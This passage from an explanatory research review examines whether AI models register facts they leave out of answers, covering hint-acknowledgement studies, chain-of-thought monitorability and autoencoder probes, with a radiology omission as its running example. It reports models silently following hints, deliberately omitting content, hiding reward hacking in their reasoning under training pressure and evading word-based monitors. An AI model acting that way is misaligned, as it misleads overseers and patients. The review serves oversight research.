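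The correct description won all 320 comparisons against descriptions from different conversations, but only 60.2% of comparisons against descriptions that differed from it in one false claim. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points, the second result is compatible with the 50% expected from guessing. Rewording the description without changing its meaning made little difference, so the verbaliser and reconstructor had apparently not developed a private code.

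This was an easy version of the problem, because the reconstructor had the true hidden state for comparison, which a human reader would not have. The test also treated the NLA's original description as correct, although such descriptions often contain errors. If the original was wrong on the point that changed, there was no reason to expect it to beat the altered version. Even so, the result fits the training objective, which rewards descriptions for identifying a hidden state but not for ruling out a close alternative.

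Sood, in *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, tested another kind of claim, whether something in the prompt changed the answer. Two open models answered survey questions with and without a nudge towards one option, such as a user's stated preference. Comparing the two answers showed whether the nudge had worked. Sood then trained a simple classifier to recover three facts from the words of the NLA descriptions:

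| What the classifier had to recover | AUC |
|---|---|
| The model's answer | At least 0.98 |
| The direction of the nudge | 0.81–0.92 |
| Whether the nudge changed the answer | 0.58–0.60 |

A linear probe on the same hidden states scored 0.06 to 0.28 higher on the last question, so the descriptions had left out information that the hidden states contained. On another dataset, the descriptions scored 0.83 to 0.92, but that dataset contained only 32 distinct claims, and similar wording may have helped the classifier.

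To find out why the information was missing, Sood added to each description a sentence stating whether the nudge had changed the answer. The true sentence gave no better reconstruction than its opposite. Training would therefore not have rewarded the verbaliser for including this information.

Sood also tested a language model as a judge of the descriptions, since many studies rely on one. Sood added an unusual word to every description of a successful nudge and to none of the others. The judge failed to detect this pattern, so a judge's failure to find something in a set of descriptions is poor evidence that it isn't there.

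A similar gap could matter when a nodule report recommends a same-day referral because of a pneumothorax it doesn't mention. An NLA description might include both the pneumothorax and the referral without indicating that the pneumothorax led to the referral. Activation patching could test that link directly.

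## Does the chain of thought mention what the answer leaves out?

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Anyone who can see that reasoning can search it for the word "pneumothorax" without a probe, a patch or the model's weights. Unlike a follow-up question, the search doesn't let the model reread the description, because the model wrote the reasoning in the same run as the report.

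Suppose the reasoning behind a nodule report includes "there is also a large left pneumothorax, but the question is about the nodule". This shows that the model registered the pneumothorax, and it is more direct evidence than a probe or a verbaliser can give, because the model put the finding into words during the narrow run itself. If the reasoning never mentions the pneumothorax, the model may have missed it or may have registered it without writing about it.

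*State over Tokens* (2025) describes reasoning text as an important part of the process that produces the answer, but not a faithful explanation of it. While writing its answer, the model can attend directly to the scan description, so a finding can influence the answer without appearing in the reasoning.

A judgement such as "this needs treatment within minutes" is better evidence that the model recognised the emergency than the word "pneumothorax" copied from the prompt. As with probes, researchers still need to check the calm version of the text too, because a cautious model might write such warnings about every scan.

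### Hints with a known effect

To measure how often reasoning leaves out something that mattered, researchers need a fact that they know influenced the answer. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic created such facts in 2025 by adding misleading hints to multiple-choice questions. Richard Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, adapted their design to 12 open-weight models:

1. The model answers a question without a hint.
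2. It answers the same question with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. If its answer changes to the hinted option, the hint counts as having influenced it.
4. In those cases only, a judge checks whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

$$\text{admission rate}=\frac{\text{influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all influenced answers}}$$

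For example, suppose a model answers 100 questions, each with a hint that points to a wrong option. It chooses the hinted option 46 times, including 6 times when it also chose that option without the hint, so 40 answers changed. The 6 don't count towards the admission rate, because the model gave those answers without any hint. If the reasoning acknowledges the hint in 10 of the 40, the rate is 25%. A few of the 40 may have changed by chance. If 4 answers would have moved to the hinted option when the model was asked again without a hint, the hints changed only about 36, and the rate is closer to 28%.

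Chen and colleagues found an admission rate of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. The models Young tested, which date from 2025 and early 2026, had higher rates overall. Across 498 questions and five kinds of written hint, they changed 10,276 answers to the hinted option and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size hardly predicted them.

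DeepSeek-R1 had an admission rate of 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice what Chen and colleagues had found. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements, and the model may have changed between the two tests. An admission rate therefore depends on the hints and the judge as much as on the model.

Young's own results show how much the judge matters. The main judge, Claude Sonnet 4, decided whether the reasoning relied on the hint. A second method first searched for telltale phrases such as "the professor said", and sent only the texts without any such phrase to a panel of three other models:

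| What the hint claimed | Main judge | Phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata gives this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer by unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |
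| **All five** | **69.7%** | **82.6%** |

The reasoning mentioned the professor in nearly every case, but the judge often found that it didn't present the professor's opinion as the reason for the answer. Only the mention matters for deciding whether a model registered a fact, so the lower figures overstate how much the reasoning leaves out. The panel may also have wrongly counted some reasoning as silent, because Young cut the text to 4,000 characters before the panel read it. The median reasoning text from one model was about 3,800 tokens, several times longer than that limit.

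The kind of fact also affects whether the chain of thought mentions it. In an experiment that Young cites, Cornish and Rogers gave DeepSeek-R1 hints on 445 logic puzzles. It acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. Unlike a helpful hint, a misleading one clashes with the model's own working, which may give the model something to comment on.

Hints also differ from a second finding on a scan because researchers select the cases in which the hint changed the answer. The hint is therefore causally used, in the sense applied to the pneumothorax. The pneumothorax may have no effect on the nodule report, and then there is no influence for the reasoning to mention. The closest parallel to a hint is the report that recommends a same-day referral but cites only the nodule.

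### Named in the reasoning, missing from the answer

A fact can be missing from both the reasoning and the answer, or it can appear in the reasoning and drop out afterwards. Only the second kind of omission is visible to someone who compares the two texts. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young counted both kinds in nearly the same set of runs, by searching the reasoning and the answer separately for words connected with each hint:

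| Hint words in the reasoning | Hint words in the answer | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Yes | No | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| No | Yes | 48 | 0.5% |
| No | No | 1,236 | 11.8% |

Across these models and hints, 7,056 answers left the hint out, but the reasoning contained it in 82% of those cases. The share of cases with the hint only in the reasoning ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash.

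On an anatomy question, Step-3.5-Flash correctly reasoned that the right main bronchus is wider, shorter and more vertical than the left, which made A the right answer. It then noted that the answer key listed C, decided to go with C, and gave only the letter "C" as its answer.

This example also shows why the 55.4% is a poor guide to omissions in a medical report. The prompt asked for exactly one of four options, and unlike a detailed nodule work-up, a one-letter answer has no room for a sentence about the hint. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, didn't mention a hint in any of its 819 influenced answers, but many of those were also a single letter.

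The keyword search probably adds to the gap. Its lists included ordinary words such as "source", "pattern", "evaluation" and "consistent", which could appear in thousands of tokens of reasoning without referring to the hint, and would appear less often in a short answer. Counting the same words in the runs without hints would show how often this happens. The result for the stolen answer key, where the hint appeared only in the reasoning in 62.7% of cases, is more reliable because words like "unauthorized" or "leaked" would rarely come up in solving a biology problem.

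Young also read more than 60 cases closely. In some, the answer was misleading as well as incomplete. On a question about diabetes and urinary catheters, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning supported one option, but its answer justified the hinted one with a biological mechanism that the reasoning had never mentioned. GPT-OSS-120B sometimes wrote that it planned to leave something out: "I will not explicitly state 'D is false' in the final reasoning". Such sentences are rare direct evidence of deliberate omission. Most cases contain none, and Young suspects that those omissions are side effects of training.

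*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) studies omissions that the researchers cause themselves. They insert a sentence into a model's reasoning with an instruction to leave out something the answer would normally include, such as Einstein, and a reason for doing so. Some reasons are mild, such as pseudo-scientific groups having misused Einstein's name, and others are extreme, such as a hatred of humans. The researchers then check whether the model reports why it left Einstein out. As the title indicates, the inserted reasoning affects what the models leave out, but they don't report this. A model's later explanation of an omission is therefore weaker evidence than the reasoning it wrote at the time.

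Nobody seems to have published a count like Young's for the nodule and the pneumothorax, but it would be easy to make. Researchers could give Shin's 64 texts to an open-weight reasoning model, ask for a detailed work-up, and sort the reports into the same four groups. "Pneumothorax" is much less likely than "source" to turn up for unrelated reasons in a text search. If the emergency appeared in the reasoning for 40 of 50 incomplete reports, the model would have put those 40 findings into words and then left them out of the report. Researchers would need a probe or a patch to test whether the model had registered the emergency in the other 10.

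### Removing the evidence behind a forecast

A hint is an artificial reason for an answer. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied a more natural case using Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B trained to predict news events. Its prompt contains a question and usually several news articles. The model writes its reasoning, then an answer and the probability that the answer is right.

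The researchers took 354 questions and removed one article at a time, which gave 1,303 comparisons. For each, they averaged the stated probability over three runs with the article and three without it. They also checked whether the wording of the reasoning changed more than it usually does between runs on the same prompt. The probability moved by more than 0.05 in 460 comparisons. In 107 of those (23%), the wording changed no more than usual.

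That 23% is a rough estimate of silent influence. An average of three runs is noisy. If single forecasts on the same prompt had a standard deviation of about 0.07, chance alone would produce roughly as many shifts of this size as the study found. A chance shift gives the reasoning nothing to mention, so some of the 107 cases may be noise. But the wording of the reasoning can change for reasons unrelated to the missing article, so some of the other 353 cases may involve influences that the reasoning didn't mention.

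The model was much more open when the researchers instead inserted a misleading fake article, written by Claude Sonnet 4, into each of 489 prompts. For 81.2% of the questions, the model's forecast followed the article and its reasoning cited it. For another 14.7%, the reasoning mentioned the article but the forecast didn't follow it. The model followed the article without mentioning it on only 12 questions (2.5%). The two experiments define silence differently, so the 2.5% and the 23% aren't directly comparable. Still, conspicuous evidence seems likely to appear in this model's reasoning, even if the model is wrong to trust it.

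The researchers also tested whether a probe could detect influences that the reasoning leaves out. They had trained it on the model's hidden states to predict whether a forecast would be correct. Across both experiments, changes in the probe's score had a rank correlation of 0.565 with changes in the stated probability. The correlation with changes in the reasoning text was 0.215, but this figure covers only the removed articles. In the 107 silent cases, the probe's score moved in the same direction as the forecast 78.5% of the time.

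Sarfati and colleagues call the probe a lie detector, which overstates what it does. The probe estimates whether the answer is correct, and so does the model's stated probability, so the two should move together whatever caused the change. The probe doesn't identify which article changed the forecast, and anyone who has run the prompt with and without the article can already see that the forecast moved. To find an omitted pneumothorax, a researcher would need a probe for the emergency itself, like the urgency probe described earlier.

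A further experiment, on a 32-billion-parameter version of the forecaster, does more to explain why an omission from the reasoning means so little. The researchers gave the model an empty reasoning section, so it had to answer at once. On 67% of the test questions, it gave the same answer it most often reached with reasoning, and reasoning raised its accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. For most questions, then, whatever determined the answer had done so before the model wrote any reasoning. The reasoning might still describe it, but the model could use it without writing it down.

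### How training changes what the reasoning contains

Developers usually train reasoning models by rewarding correct final answers. Young suggests that this explains much of the difference between reasoning and answer, because the model learns to produce a clean answer while nothing discourages it from mentioning a hint in its reasoning. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the finding that very few responses mentioned the hint only in the answer. It also implies that the reasoning is informative partly because developers don't score its content.

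Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run that put direct pressure on the written reasoning and was not part of any production model. In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Cheng (2026) quotes the results on *reward hacking*, which means taking shortcuts to a high score without doing the task properly. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions that indicate hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

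If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, silent hacks became about four times as common (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2), while openly mentioned ones fell by only about 10% (1.26 × 63.6 ÷ 88.8). Vocabulary fell by much more, 61%, so the model may have kept mentioning many of its hacks in fewer or milder words. If so, a monitor that searched for particular words would have missed more than a careful reader would.

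In a comparable Google run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the change. Similarly, if a developer penalised reasoning that strays from the user's question, the model might stop writing "there is also a large left pneumothorax" while still registering the finding just as strongly. The rate of mentions measured before the penalty would then be no guide to the new model.

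Reasoning can become misleading even if no penalty targets it. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes open models that learned to exploit faulty tests during training. When the researchers added a KL penalty, a common way to keep a model's outputs close to those of the original model, a model still learned to cheat, but its reasoning described an honest attempt at the task. A plausible explanation is that honest-sounding reasoning resembles what the original model would have written, which keeps the penalty low.

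Better pretraining may weaken the method too. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI studied models' ability to solve problems without written steps and to control what their reasoning says when told to. Both abilities could make the reasoning less informative. Models got better at solving problems without written steps as they got better at predicting text (lower *perplexity*), and with some changes of architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase their control over what the reasoning says. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the link with perplexity.

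The OpenAI researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies. A model that can assess a pneumothorax without writing about it may still write about it, and one that can keep a word out of its reasoning on request may never do so unprompted. But as models gain these abilities, a finding's absence from the chain of thought becomes slightly weaker evidence that the model didn't consider it. A model that can judge a finding's urgency in a single pass through its layers can do so without leaving a trace in the text, unlike one that needs written steps.

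Findings on how well models can control their visible reasoning changed during 2026. In March, OpenAI reported that several frontier models were surprisingly bad at it. Larger models did somewhat better, but more post-training and longer reasoning made control worse. By December, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that newer models solve harder problems without visible reasoning and have more control over what their reasoning shows. In the accompanying technical report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening faster than they had expected.

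The trend varies between developers. Cheng says that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its reasoning than any other current model, and that nobody noticed at its release because the benchmark didn't exist yet. OpenAI's system card for Astra, quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*, reports that the model's reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than that of earlier models.

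Reading the reasoning still helps. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors with access to a model's reasoning outperform those that see only its actions, and that longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor. Training can also make reasoning easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) reports this effect in three deliberately degraded models after an extra training stage that rewarded reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. The models' reasoning and output also became more consistent with each other.

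That kind of training doesn't reward the model for mentioning the pneumothorax in its reasoning if the nodule report would be the same with or without it, because the mention wouldn't help anyone predict the report. The model could also make its reasoning and report more consistent by adding the finding to the report or by dropping it from the reasoning, but only the first would help the patient.

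### When users can't read the reasoning

All the counts in Young's two studies come from models whose full reasoning is available. Providers of commercial models often show users only a summary of the reasoning, or none of it. For example, when GPT-5 omitted the critical findings in the radiology texts, Shin could examine only its answers.

A summary of the reasoning may omit a finding that the reasoning mentions. If the model's reasoning contains 3,000 words on the nodule and one sentence on the pneumothorax, a summariser may reasonably cut that sentence. A finding's absence from the summary is therefore even weaker evidence that the model didn't register it than its absence from the reasoning itself. A mention in the summary is still some evidence that the model registered the finding, provided that the summariser saw only the reasoning. If the summariser also saw the scan description,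 it could have added the pneumothorax itself, as the second model did in Shin's remedy.

The provider has access to the full reasoning, so it could compare that reasoning with every answer and add a warning whenever the reasoning includes an urgent finding that the answer omits. It could do this without showing the reasoning to anyone. A hospital that wants to run the comparison itself needs a model that returns its complete reasoning, which usually means an open-weight model.
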